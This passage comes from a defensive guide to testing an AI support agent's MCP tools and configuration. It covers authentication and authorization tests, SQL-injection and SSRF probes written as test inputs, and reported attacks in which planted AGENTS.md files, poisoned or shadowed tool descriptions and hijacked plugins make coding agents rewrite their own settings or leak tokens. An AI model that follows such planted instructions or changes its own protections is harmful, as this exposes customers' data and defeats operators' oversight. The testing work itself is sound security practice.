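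An agent removes the accidental protection that an application's screens provide. It can send any request its tools allow, with any order number, and text it has read may influence which number it picks. It can also send requests in a sequence that no page permits. A staff screen might show the refund button only after the warehouse has recorded a return, but the agent can call the refund tool before then. The tester should therefore request a refund for an item that the shop requires customers to return, before anyone has returned it. If the refund goes through, only the screen was enforcing the sequence.

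An attacker may be able to call the APIs behind an agent's tools directly, without going through the agent. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from a maker of security-testing software, describes an MCP server as a web API that accepts requests from any client that can send them. Testers can also use this direct access to send exact requests with ordinary API-testing programs and get the same answer each time.

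### Six faults and the requests that reveal them

The table uses three standard web status codes. A server returns 401 when a credential is missing or invalid, 403 when a valid credential doesn't permit the action, and 429 when a caller has sent too many requests. The fourth row assumes the engineers have added a tool that fetches a photo from a link so that customers can show the damage.

| Fault | Test request | Right response | Wrong response |
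|---|---|---|---|
| No authentication | Order 48213, with no credential | 401 and no data | The order |
| No check that this user may see this record | Customer B's order, with customer A's ticket open | "Not found" | B's name, address and purchases |
| Unvalidated parameter | "48213 OR 1=1" as the order number | "Invalid order number" | Every order in the database |
| Request redirected to an internal address | A photo link that points to the stand-in for the cloud's credential service | A refusal, and nothing in the stand-in's log | Any entry in that log |
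| Token passed on to another service | A $40 refund, while the stand-in payment service records the token it receives | A token issued for the payment service | The token that the agent presented |
| No rate limit | 500 valid lookups in a minute | 429 once the caller reaches the limit | 500 orders |

**Authentication.** *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 public MCP servers in July 2026 and found fixed tokens whose values were often predictable or even empty, so the tester should try an empty token and a few obvious guesses. PortSwigger warns of authentication that fails open, letting a request through when the check goes wrong. It also warns that hiding a tool from some users doesn't stop them from calling it. To test for this, the tester logs in to an account whose tool list doesn't show the refund tool and calls that tool by name.

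In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a server connected to a company's customer database. Its owners had meant it for internal use, but it was open to the internet and had no authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

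**Parameters.** The third row tests for SQL injection. The condition "1=1" is true of every order, so a vulnerable API returns them all. Attackers can also inject operating system commands through parameters. Padilla tested for this by sending characters that separate one command from the next and looking for output, delays or error messages showing that the server had interpreted them. The testing program reported this fault on 38 of the 414 servers.

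The tester should cover every parameter, including those that users never type. Many APIs return long lists in pages, and the client requests the next page by sending a marker for where it starts. Padilla replaced such markers with file paths to see whether the server would read a file. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gives a similar example of an agent that does mathematics. The formula and the answer both look valid, but a separate "context" parameter makes the server read or write files.

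**Internal addresses.** In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly. A common target is the fixed internal address from which many cloud machines can request their own credentials. Padilla's program reported this fault on 29 servers. It looked for cloud data in the response or an unusual delay, and in one confirmed case the server took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of 0.3. Delays are indirect evidence, but in the shop's copy the tester can check the stand-in's log to see whether a request arrived.

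A filter that blocks the internal address as normally written may miss other ways of reaching it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, attackers write the address in an unusual number format, use a harmless-looking link that redirects to it, or use a domain name that points somewhere safe during the check and somewhere internal a moment later. The same guidance describes an attack through an MCP server's login information. When the harness connects to a new server, it follows links from that server to find out where to log in, and a malicious supplier can point those links at the shop's internal network. The tester should try internal addresses both in tool arguments and in a test server's login information.

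If a tool forwards the agent's own token, anyone who holds that token may be able to call the service behind the tool directly and bypass any limits or checks in the tool. The service's log may also show the wrong caller, which could lead someone investigating a false refund to the wrong system.

**Rate limits.** If a normal ticket needs about five lookups, the shop might allow 20 per ticket and 2,000 a day for the agent. Even if the order API had no other checks, copying 200,000 customers' records one at a time through that agent would take 100 days, long enough for someone to notice. The limit has to count records as well as requests, because one search could return thousands. The NSA adds that a few legitimate but very complex tasks can exhaust a server, so the tester should also send one search that needs a lot of processing. Padilla left overload tests out of the survey because they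 could have disrupted live services, but the shop can run them on a copy of its own system.

### What MCP leaves to the people who use it

MCP leaves much of the protection of a tool call to the people who build the client and server. In May 2026, the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warned that adoption had outpaced the development of the protocol's security. Among the protections it lists as optional, missing or left to implementers are:

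- linking a request to an identity
- separate permissions to read, create, change and delete
- the expiry, renewal and revocation of tokens
- fresh approval when a connected server gains new abilities
- strict validation of the data that clients and servers exchange
- separation between the data of different tasks
- audit logs detailed enough to reconstruct an incident
- protection against carrying out the same request twice

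Repeated requests have become a more pressing problem for the shop since the NSA wrote, because the July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the means of resuming a broken response. A client that loses the connection must send the request again under a new request number. If the connection breaks after the payment service has paid a $40 refund but before the answer arrives, the second request could trigger another $40 payment. The tester cuts the connection at that moment, lets the harness retry, and checks that the ledger shows only one payment. The refund service can prevent the duplicate by giving each approved refund its own identifier and paying it only once.

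The NSA also describes cases from real products, including the server that connects agents to GitHub. The user granted this server blanket access, so its tools could read and write across public and private repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could copy private content into a public repository without the user realising. A tester can check whether access is this broad by granting access for work on one repository, putting an invented phrase in another private one, and requesting the phrase through the tool layer.

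Researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that already used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's messages, and the attack didn't require a flaw in the WhatsApp server. Testing the order server alone would miss an attack like this, so the tester should repeat the important tests with a hostile test server also connected to the agent.

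CVE-2025-49596 was a vulnerability in MCP Inspector, a program that developers use to test MCP servers. The program accepted unverified input, and an attacker could use crafted messages to run code on the machine where it was installed. Version 0.14.1 fixed it. Testers should check the versions of their own tools before they start, since their computers may hold credentials and notes on every weakness found so far.

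The NSA's examples include both researchers' demonstrations and faults found in deployed systems, but it gives no figures for how common such faults are. Its recommendation that a company scan its own network for MCP servers is easy to follow and would probably have found the open customer database. The scans need repeating because servers can change the port they listen on.

OWASP's MCP Top 10 also deals mostly with risks outside the model. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports that mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets come first on the list, and that eight of the ten categories concern infrastructure such as credentials, permissions and identity. The other two concern text that an agent reads and acts on. Dhamsania attributes this count to the NSA, but links to another company's comparison of the NSA's advice with the OWASP list. The count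 doesn't measure how often each kind of attack happens.

### How the authorization rules changed

MCP launched in November 2024 without an authorization framework. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its original use, which was connecting clients and servers on the same computer. Developers who put a server online were left to devise their own protection, and some used none.

In March 2025, the first revision of MCP added a framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025), so developers no longer had to invent a login scheme. According to Zhou and colleagues, the framework also required clients, the parts of the harness that talk to MCP servers, to use PKCE, a protection against stolen login codes. After a user approves access, the authorization server sends a short-lived code through the browser, and the client exchanges it for a token. With PKCE, the client first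 sends a scrambled version of a random secret and must reveal the secret to complete the exchange, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.

In June 2025, the next changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025) classified MCP servers as services that accept tokens. Parecki (2025) explained that a separate authorization server would now handle logins and issue the tokens, so developers of MCP servers no longer had to build these functions. Clients also had to name the server they wanted a token for. This prevents a malicious server from reusing a token at another server, provided that the second server checks which server the token was issued for.

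In November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) added a way for clients to request more permissions when they need them. A client can then start with few permissions, which limits what someone can do with a stolen early token. It also required servers to return 403 to requests from web pages with an invalid origin, so that a hostile page in a user's browser can't call an MCP server running on the same computer.

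The November revision also recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves. Under the older method, dynamic client registration, any program can send its details to an open address and receive an identifier. Under the new method, the identifier is a web address where the client publishes its details, which makes an identity harder to invent on the spot. Dissanayaka (2026) cautions in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that this identifies a client but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. The authorization server still has to decide which clients to accept.

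The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated dynamic registration but kept it for compatibility. Clients must now keep each authorization server's credentials separate and never use them with another server. The revision also tightened the defence against mix-up attacks, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) describes. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who controls one of the harness's two authorization servers tries to get the harness to send that server a login code issued by the honest one. To prevent this, the login response can name its issuer, and the client compares that name with the one it recorded before the login began.

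Press accounts differ on whether this check is mandatory. Dhamsania's table lists it as required since July, but the same article advises readers to adopt it "ahead of it becoming mandatory". The official text in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives clients and authorization servers different duties:

- A client must check the issuer whenever the response names one.
- If the authorization server has announced that it names itself, the client must reject a response without a name.
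- Authorization servers are only advised to name themselves. If one neither announces nor does so, the client proceeds without the protection.

The maintainers expect a later revision to make naming the issuer mandatory.

Authorization is still optional in the July 2026 MCP rules, so a server with no login can comply with the protocol. However, Sohail (2026) states in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* that MCP has required OAuth for all hosted servers since June 2025.

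The July revision also removed sessions, the protocol's way of linking a series of requests. A server that needs to remember something between requests can give the client a handle, such as a shopping-cart number, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that an attacker could use prompt injection to read or plant such a handle. A stolen handle is useful only if the server accepts it from anyone who has it. The official guidance forbids treating possession of a handle as authentication and advises servers to tie each handle to the verified user.

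### A test list from the current rules

The table lists tests for the main rules, using "must" and "should" as the official wording does. The login tests apply only where a person approves access through a browser.

| Part under test | Test | Expected result | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | Send an expired token, then one with a changed character | 401 both times | Must |
| MCP server | Present a valid token issued for a different server | Rejection | Must |
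| MCP server | Make a successful request, then repeat it without the token | 401 | Must |
| MCP server | Request a refund with a read-only token | 403, naming the missing permission | Should |
| MCP server | Compare the token it receives with the token it sends to the next service | Two different tokens | Must |
| MCP server | Use customer A's handle with customer B's token | Refusal | Should |
| Client | Return a login response that names the wrong issuer | The client discards the code | Must |
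| Client | Offer an authorization server that doesn't list support for PKCE | The client stops | Must |
| Client | Switch to a new authorization server | The client registers again and doesn't send the old credentials | Must |
| Authorization server | Change the address to which it should send the login code | Refusal | Must |

The shop may need to treat a "should" in the protocol as a requirement. If customer A's handle opens customer B's return request, the shop has leaked B's data.

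The rules don't cover MCP servers that run on the agent's own machine. The official advice is for these servers to take credentials from the environment, where NVIDIA's testers found secrets that an agent could print. A local server therefore also needs the secret search from the previous section.

A server can pass every test in the table and still return customer B's order to customer A. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), a security vendor's review of the release candidate, notes that the specification still does not cover authorizing each request, identifying agents, handling delegation or keeping an audit trail.

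### How many public servers meet the rules

No survey has tested public servers against the full July 2026 rules. The best evidence is a May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth, the system on which the rules are built.

Many of the open servers may pose little risk. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, although the exposed customer database was an exception.

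They then tested 119 of the OAuth servers closely and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Of these servers, 81 let a client omit or weaken PKCE, and 114 let a stranger register a client with any return address. To exploit the second flaw, an attacker registers a client whose return address is the attacker's own server, then sends the victim a genuine login link containing that client's identifier. When the victim approves, the login code goes to the attacker, who trades it for a token. PKCE doesn't prevent this because the attacker started the login and so knows the secret.

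The 119 servers aren't a fair sample of all OAuth servers. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that offered dynamic registration, and they had to leave out 316 protected by strict company controls, so they were more likely to miss better-defended servers. Their results don't show that every OAuth server has a flaw, but a tester who finds dynamic registration switched on should try registering a false return address.

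The one scan that counted servers whose tools worked without a credential found 106 out of 464, or about 23%. Padilla's survey reports a higher figure, with 91.8% of the 414 tested servers lacking OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require an API key. The survey also excluded servers that answered the first request with an authentication error, which removed many of the protected ones.

Padilla also found that 193 of those 464 servers were gone three days later. A supplier's server may be replaced or disappear before release, so the shop should repeat at least the first three tests in the table shortly before deployment.

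### Checks in each server or in a shared gateway

If the shop eventually uses ten MCP servers, its engineers can build the checks into each one or send all calls through a gateway, a program that checks every request before passing it on. Dhamsania recommends a gateway for more than a handful of servers because it applies the same rules to all of them.

Sohail's measurements fit that advice. Of 76 servers that responded, 56 were behind the shared gateway of Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers. None of those 56 let a stranger list its tools, while seven of the other 20 did. The sample is small, and Sohail notes that developers who choose Smithery may be more careful.

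A gateway also concentrates failures. Suppose engineers forget an essential check 5% of the time. If they add it separately to ten servers, the chance that at least one server is left open without it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, but in those cases usually only one or two are open. If they add it once, in a gateway, the chance of a mistake is 5%, but that mistake opens all ten servers. The average number of open servers is 0.5 either way, so the gateway is safer only if the team uses the effort it saves to review and test the gateway more thoroughly.

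Outages follow the same pattern. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time still stops every agent that uses it for almost nine hours a year. In Sohail's sample, 65 of the 76 servers were on Cloudflare's network, so one failure there could have cut off most of them. The share was that high partly because 150 of the 179 addresses Sohail tried came from Smithery's directory.

Dhamsania writes that Microsoft and the NSA both favour putting identity, permissions and logging in a layer in front of every server, but the NSA is more cautious. It mentions ordinary proxies as a way to carry out many of its recommendations, yet describes proxies designed for MCP as limited and still maturing, and advises caution when they handle sensitive data.

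For the shop, the gateway can reject invalid tokens, count requests and keep a common log, while each API continues to check access to its own records. The gateway needs four tests:

1. Call the order API from inside the shop's network without going through the gateway. The API should refuse.
2. Stop the part of the gateway that makes access decisions. Requests should fail instead of passing unchecked.
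3. Send a request whose header names the order lookup while its body calls the refund tool. Since July, MCP requests over the web carry the name of the tool in a header, and a gateway may read only the header while the server acts on the body. The server should reject the mismatch.
4. If the gateway adds a header that identifies the customer, forge that header in a request sent directly to the API. The API should reject it.

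The drawback of the second test is that if requests fail whenever the gateway does, the shop's support stops too. The team therefore needs a way for staff to handle urgent tickets by hand. Otherwise, someone under pressure on a busy day may switch off the checks.

### The order API, worked through

A gateway can confirm that a token is valid, but it normally has no record of which customer placed an order. The order API has that record, so it should check that customers access only their own orders.

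As *Why MCP security is different* points out, a tool request doesn't inherently tell an MCP server which user started it, but with token exchange the token can name the customer. The check then takes three steps:

1. The API reads the customer's identity from the verified token and ignores any customer number in the request itself.
2. It searches for order 48213 only among that customer's orders.
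3. If it finds nothing, it answers "not found", exactly as it would for an order that doesn't exist. A different answer would let an attacker find out which order numbers are real.

The table shows how many other customers' records an attacker could reach with enough time and no rate limit.

| Attack | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the attacker's own ticket hijacks the agent | 199,999 | 0 |
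| Hidden text in customer B's ticket hijacks the agent | All 200,000 | B's only |
| A thief copies the credential in use during B's ticket | All 200,000 | B's only |
| The attacker opens a ticket under B's email address, which the shop doesn't verify | All 200,000 | B's, and one more for each address tried |
| The engineers add the check to "get order" but forget "search orders" | All 200,000 | All 200,000 |

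The last two rows describe mistakes that a single successful test would miss. To find the first, the tester logs in as customer A, types customer B's email address into the ticket form and asks for B's latest order. To find the second, the tester repeats the cross-customer request for every operation that returns order data, including searches, exports and older versions of the API that are still running.

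Until the shop has tokens that name the customer, the harness can compare each returned record with the customer on the open ticket and withhold any that don't match. This would stop a hijacked agent from seeing other people's orders, but a thief who calls the API directly with the shared key could still copy everything.

A line in the agent's instructions telling it to look up only the current customer's orders can't replace the check on every API operation. The line is much quicker to add, and it is worth adding because it should reduce accidental mistakes and make the remaining refusals more informative. But suppose one malicious ticket in a thousand gets past it, and the API has a search that returns the whole database of 200,000 records. Each malicious ticket then exposes 200 records on average (0.001 × 200,000). With the check, an attacker who writes from a verified account gets nobody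 else's records, however many tickets they send. The instruction also has no effect on anyone who calls the API without the agent.

The model may not be able to determine the right answer either. A customer might write, "My husband placed the order, but I'm the one dealing with it," and the ticket may contain nothing that confirms or disproves this. The shop can let the husband approve the request through his own account, and the authorization server then issues a token for that order only.

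## Testing whether configurations are signed and the signatures checked

An order API that checks every request protects customers only if the agent calls the real API, and the configuration file sets the address it calls. Anyone who can write to the shop's shared folder can replace that address with their own server's. Even if the next ticket is harmless and the model makes no mistake, the order tool will then send its lookup to that server, along with the shared key that opens every customer's record.

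### What counts as configuration

An agent's configuration is rarely confined to one file, and some of it may come from outside the company.

| Configuration | What it controls | What one edit could do in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The standing text at the start of every request to the model | Make the agent refund every complaint without looking up the order |
| Tool descriptions | How the model chooses and fills in a tool; an MCP server usually supplies them | Make the model copy customers' addresses into another tool's arguments |
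| MCP settings | Which servers the harness uses, and the commands that start local ones | Run an attacker's program the next time the harness starts |
| Skills | Extra instructions and scripts | Run a changed script with the agent's access |
| AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md | Project instructions that coding agents read when they start in a folder | Make an engineer's coding agent install a malicious package |
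| Permission policies | Which actions need approval, and what the sandbox allows | Remove the approval step for large refunds |

One sentence in an agent's English instructions can change its behavior as much as a new function would. Companies usually protect program code with reviews and restricted access, but may treat the instructions as documentation. Dehghantanha counts the system prompt, along with the model's weights, the sandbox and the store of secrets, as part of the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the whole system's security.

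Attackers already use settings files in this way. Google Cloud describes a settings file that came with a supposed coding challenge. When someone opened the project folder in a code editor, the settings caused code to be downloaded and run in memory. Someone submitted the file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many security products, but the products did not detect it for several days. Google's analysts linked it to a threat actor they were already tracking.

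The tester lists the shop's configuration by recording every file the harness opens while it starts, because the documentation may be incomplete. Updates can change the list. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that since September Claude Code has read AGENTS.md in folders that have no CLAUDE.md, so it may now take instructions from a file it ignored in August.

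### How attackers change it

Hidden instructions in a tool's description can influence how the agent uses other tools, even if it never calls that tool, because the harness normally sends the model the descriptions of all connected tools. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a variant called tool shadowing, in which a malicious server registers a tool under the same name as a legitimate one. The malicious tool's description may add a general rule, such as running this tool before any other. The NSA warns that some systems look up tool names in public registries or local modules and can load an attacker's code when two names collide. To check for this, the tester can connect a server that offers a second tool called "refund". The harness should reject the duplicate or distinguish the two tools by server.

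**A tool can change after it is approved.** The NSA notes that the malicious server in the WhatsApp attack described earlier showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. A reviewer who read the description only at installation would have approved it. The tester's server should therefore change its description after several calls, and the harness should stop using the tool until someone has reviewed the new text. Some scanners, including the one presented in *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), look for poisoned descriptions and for differences from a recorded baseline.

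An attacker without permission to edit a project can still change it through a malicious software package. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) describes an NVIDIA demonstration in which such a package ran during a routine build step, checked for signs of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. The file's instructions made the agent insert five-minute delays into the developer's program.

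A user's earlier approval may cover such a file. According to Antunovic's vendor blog post *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, researchers reported in February 2026 that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI remember a user's approval of a project folder in all later sessions. All three developers closed the report without a fix. The approval applies to the folder, so it doesn't lapse when someone adds a file.

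**An agent can be made to rewrite its own settings.** IBM's testers inferred from OpenClaw's design that an injected instruction could make it switch off its own protections. Other researchers have since carried out such attacks. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) used 696 malicious variants of six bug reports from two open-source projects, and attacks that targeted AGENTS.md succeeded 79% of the time. Once an agent has changed that file, the attack can affect later sessions in which the agent never reads the bug report.

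### Forever Security's tests on Codex and Claude Code

Forever Security, which sells monitoring for agents, reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October 2026) that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package. The agent was following a planted AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

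The company demonstrated one possible route, in which a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click and set the file's name and contents. If the user later starts a coding agent in that folder, the agent treats the file as its project instructions. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration page and received a harmless AGENTS.md. By default, Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without asking, though they show a notification. Brave asked for approval.

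The researchers tested Codex in an isolated virtual machine, using the attacker's own file unchanged. The 13 KB file looked like dull engineering guidelines, with the harmful part near the end. Whatever task the user gave it, Codex first added a new tool server to its own settings, and the command that started this server installed the package. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, quotes the company as saying the attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a stand-in that only opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. Because the changed settings apply to the whole computer, later Codex sessions in any folder would also run the attacker's command.

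Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers wrote a different file for it. They presented a settings change as the address of a company's internal gateway. If Claude Code saved the change, it sent its requests to the researchers' server, with the user's login token in each one. Markovic reports a success rate of about 50%. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that the server could then reply in place of the model and send commands for the agent to run. A separate attack, through a second agent that Claude Code started, ran code within the same session about a fifth of the time.

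The two main rates don't show how much safer one product is, because the files and the goals differed. They also apply only once the file is in place and the user has started the agent there. Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but it sells monitoring, so it has a reason to stress the danger, and its customers may not be typical.

The company also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its folder's AGENTS.md is working as designed. That seems too generous to them. Operating systems can mark a downloaded file with its origin, and a coding agent could check for that mark before following the file. A developer could also stop an agent from changing its own settings unless a person approves the change outside the agent.

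The shop's support agent doesn't read a Downloads folder, but the engineers who maintain it may use coding agents. If one of those agents can write to the shared folder, a web page could change the support agent's instructions through it. The tester should try to edit every configuration file from the accounts the agents run under, and the operating system should block every attempt. After a successful attack, someone has to delete the planted file, undo the settings the agent changed and replace any tokens it exposed.

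### How signing works

With a digital signature, the harness can detect an edit to the file, whoever made it. Signing and checking take five steps:

1. **Put the file in a standard form.** Two copies can have the same meaning but different bytes, for example because Windows and Linux end lines differently. A fixed rule turns both into the same bytes. For a plain text file, the simplest rule is to sign the bytes exactly as they are.
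2. **Hash it.** A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one character produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.
3. **Sign the hash.** The approver's software combines the hash with a private key to produce the signature.
4. **Store the signature with the file.** It can sit in the same shared folder, because nobody can make a valid signature for a changed file without the private key.
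5. **Verify it at every load.** The harness repeats the first two steps on the file it has found, then uses the matching public key to check the signature.

If f is the file, C(f) its standard form and H the hash function, the signature is s = Sign(private key, H(C(f))). The harness loads f only if Verify(public key, H(C(f)), s) succeeds. The public key must come from somewhere that people who can edit the folder can't change, or an attacker could replace the file, the signature and the key together.

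If each file is signed separately, an attacker could combine today's instructions with last spring's looser permission policy, and both signatures would be genuine. It's safer to sign one manifest, a list with the hash of every configuration file. The manifest should also contain the agent's name, a version number and an expiry date. The shop has twelve agents, and without the name someone could copy the stock agent's signed configuration over the support agent's.

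### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A company can also pin a hash, which means storing the hash of an approved file and checking the file against it at every load. Pinning needs no private key. A public log adds to signing by recording each signature where anyone can look for it.

| Method | What a successful check proves | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | The file is identical to the one whose hash someone stored | Changing the stored hash |
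| Signature | Someone with the private key signed exactly this file | Stealing the key, or restoring an old signed file |
| Signature in a public log | The same, and the signature was in the log by a certain time | Taking over the signer's account while nobody is watching the log |

Pinning suits a file that rarely changes, such as a supplier's tool description. If all twelve agents share an instruction file that changes five times a week, engineers have to update sixty pins a week. If they sign the file instead, they only need to sign it five times a week and don't have to change the agents' settings.

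Sigstore, an open-source project, is the best-known system that combines signatures with a public log. The approver logs in with an existing account, and a certificate service issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the account to a new key. The approver's computer signs the file and discards the key, and the log records the signature. The harness later checks the signature, the account named in the certificate, and the time of the log entry, which must fall within those ten minutes.

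With Sigstore, there is no long-lived signing key to steal, but anyone who takes over the approver's account can sign. The company can detect this by comparing the log's entries with its own list of releases and investigating any signature it didn't expect. Otherwise, the log helps only after the damage is done. The public log also reveals the signer's account and the file's hash, though not the file itself. A company that objects to this can run a private log.

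### A pin that four coding agents never checked

Plugins for coding agents often come from marketplaces, which can pin each plugin to a reviewed version. The pin is a commit hash, the identifier that the version-control program Git gives to one exact state of a project. In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* showed that a pin is useless if the software doesn't compare it with what it has loaded.

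Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned version from Git but didn't check which version they received. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could create a branch (a line of development) with the pinned hash as its name, and Git would then supply the branch's malicious code. With automatic updates on, the user didn't have to click anything. Constantin (2026) describes this flaw in *Plugin4Shell*.

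GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, so this version of the attack needed a different host. A different variant affected Gemini CLI. Sakis (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* on 21 September that Claude Code was fixed as of version 2.1.179 and Codex as of 0.146.0. Copilot had no fix at that point, and Google had discontinued Gemini CLI. AIR Security sells its own plugin marketplace, but the fixes from two developers support its account.

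A tester who only read the marketplace's settings would have seen a correct pin and passed all four products. A tester has to supply something that doesn't match the pin and see whether the software refuses it.

### The tests

The tester runs these tests on the copy with a test signing key. Each altered file contains a different harmless phrase, and the tester looks for it in the text the harness sends to the model. Asking the agent which instructions it has is less reliable, because the model may leave some out or invent others.

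| Test | Expected result | What a failure usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Load the signed configuration unchanged | The agent starts | The check refuses everything |
| Change one character | Refusal and an alert | The harness never compares the hash |
| Delete the signature | Refusal | The harness checks signatures only where it finds one |
| Sign the file with a new key of the tester's own | Refusal | Any valid signature is enough |
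| Sign it with a revoked key | Refusal | The harness has an old list of trusted keys |
| Restore last month's configuration with its genuine signature | Refusal | The harness ignores the version number |
| Copy in the stock agent's signed configuration | Refusal | The harness ignores the agent's name |
| Change the file between check and use | The agent gets the approved text, or doesn't start | The harness reads the file twice |
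| Add an instruction file that isn't in the manifest | Its phrase never reaches the model | The harness verifies some files and loads others unchecked |
| Replace the trusted public key from the agent's account | The operating system refuses | An attacker can choose whom the harness trusts |

**Revoked keys.** Suppose a thief copies the signing key on 10 March and the shop revokes it on 14 March. The current configuration, signed on 1 March, is genuine. But the thief can write "1 March" in a forged one, so the harness can't rely on a date that the signer supplied. A log entry or a timestamp from an independent service can show that the genuine configuration was signed before the theft. Without either, the shop has to sign everything again with a new key. The tester should also disconnect the harness from the source of its key list, revoke a key, and measure how long the harness keeps accepting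 the key.

An attacker may be able to roll a configuration back to an older version, because the old signature stays valid when a new version appears. Suppose version 14 of the shop's configuration let the agent email anyone and version 15 removed that permission. An attacker with access to the folder could put back version 14 with its original signature. To prevent this, the harness has to record the highest version it has accepted and refuse anything lower. It must store that number outside the container, because otherwise a new container would have no record of version 15 and would accept version 14. The tester should therefore try the rollback twice, once after an ordinary restart and once with a fresh container.

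If the new configuration is broken, the engineers can go back to an old one by signing its text again as version 16. An attacker can also block updates so that the agent never receives version 15, and the agent can't detect this from version numbers. If signatures expire after 30 days, the agent can run on an outdated configuration for at most 30 days.

Some programs open a file to verify it and then open it again to load it. An attacker who swaps the file between the two reads gets an unapproved version loaded. The harness should read the file once, then verify and load those same bytes.

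A script that swaps the file at random moments can easily miss this fault. If each start has a 0.2% chance of hitting the gap, there is about a 14% chance that 1,000 starts will all miss it. It's more reliable to pause the harness just after the check, swap the file and then resume. The gap may also be much longer than a fraction of a second. If the harness verifies the configuration at start-up but reads the instructions again for each ticket, an attacker can swap the file at any time while the harness is running.

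If the harness refuses to run when the configuration fails its signature check, anyone who can damage the file can stop the agent. The harness can keep a copy of the last approved configuration somewhere safe and run with that copy while someone investigates.

### How far signing has come

**MCP tools.** *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, noted that the protocol had no built-in way for clients to check that a tool had not changed since approval. It lists signatures, hash pins and a permanent public record of changes as missing. *ETDI* (2025) had already proposed that the supplier sign each tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and permissions, and that the client be required to verify the signature. The supplier can include a hash of the API's published contract, so that the client can detect a change to the contract even when the description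 stays the same.

Such a signature still doesn't cover the program running on a supplier's server. The supplier can start copying every email to a third party without changing the description or contract. *MCP-38* also warns of servers that load part of their code from elsewhere while they run. The shop has more control if it runs its own copy of the tool from a signed package that fixes the version of everything it uses.

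**Agents that call other agents.** Under the A2A protocol, an agent publishes a card that describes its abilities, address and login requirements so that other agents can find and call it. Version 0.3, released in July 2025, let publishers sign these cards but didn't require it. If the shop's agent relies on another company's agent, the tester should change the address in one copy of that agent's card and remove the signature from another. The shop's client should reject both copies. A valid signature only identifies who published the card, so the other agent may still behave differently from its description.

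Some catalogues now sign the skills they offer. AIR Security reports an earlier investigation that found 925 skills hijacked through the repositories behind them, which affected 134,000 agents. Signatures would help against such hijacks if the maintainer kept the signing key separate from the repository, but if signing needs only the repository's login, a hijacker can sign too.

**Messages.** The NSA also recommends signing the messages between MCP components. MCP relies on an encrypted connection to protect messages in transit and has no built-in way to detect a changed message. A gateway between the agent and the refund service has to decrypt each message to inspect it, so a compromised gateway could change a $40 refund to $400. A signature inside the message would stay with it through the gateway, so the refund service could check whether the message had changed. The agency also wants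 messages to carry an expiry time and data for detecting repeated messages. None of this is part of MCP, so the client and server developers have to add it and agree on a format.

If the shop signs refund requests, the tester can change the amount at the gateway, send the same message twice, and hold another message back until it has expired. The refund service should reject the changed message, the repeat and the late one. The tester should also let the gateway reformat a message without changing its meaning. If the service rejects the reformatted message, the programs that sign and check messages probably put them into standard form differently, and someone under pressure may switch off the check. Like the transaction tokens described earlier, a signature doesn't help if a hijacked model put the wrong amount in the request.

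### A record of what the agent loaded

Suppose the agent paid a false refund on Tuesday and someone corrected the configuration on Wednesday. The tool logs will show the refund, but an investigator also needs to know which instructions the agent had at the time. A signed start-up record can show this. Each time an agent starts, a separate program records the agent's name, the time, the model, the harness version, the configuration's version and hash, and the key used to approve it. The program signs the record and stores it where the agent can't change it.

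The system that starts the containers is a better choice than the harness for signing the record, since a compromised harness could sign a false one. The record should also cover any configuration that the harness loads later, or it will be out of date after the first change.

The tester starts the agent with a known configuration and compares the hash in the record with one computed separately. The tester then tries to edit and delete the record from the agent's account, which should fail. Last, the tester supplies an altered configuration and checks that the records also show the refusal, because repeated refusals may be the first sign of an attack.

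### What a valid signature leaves open

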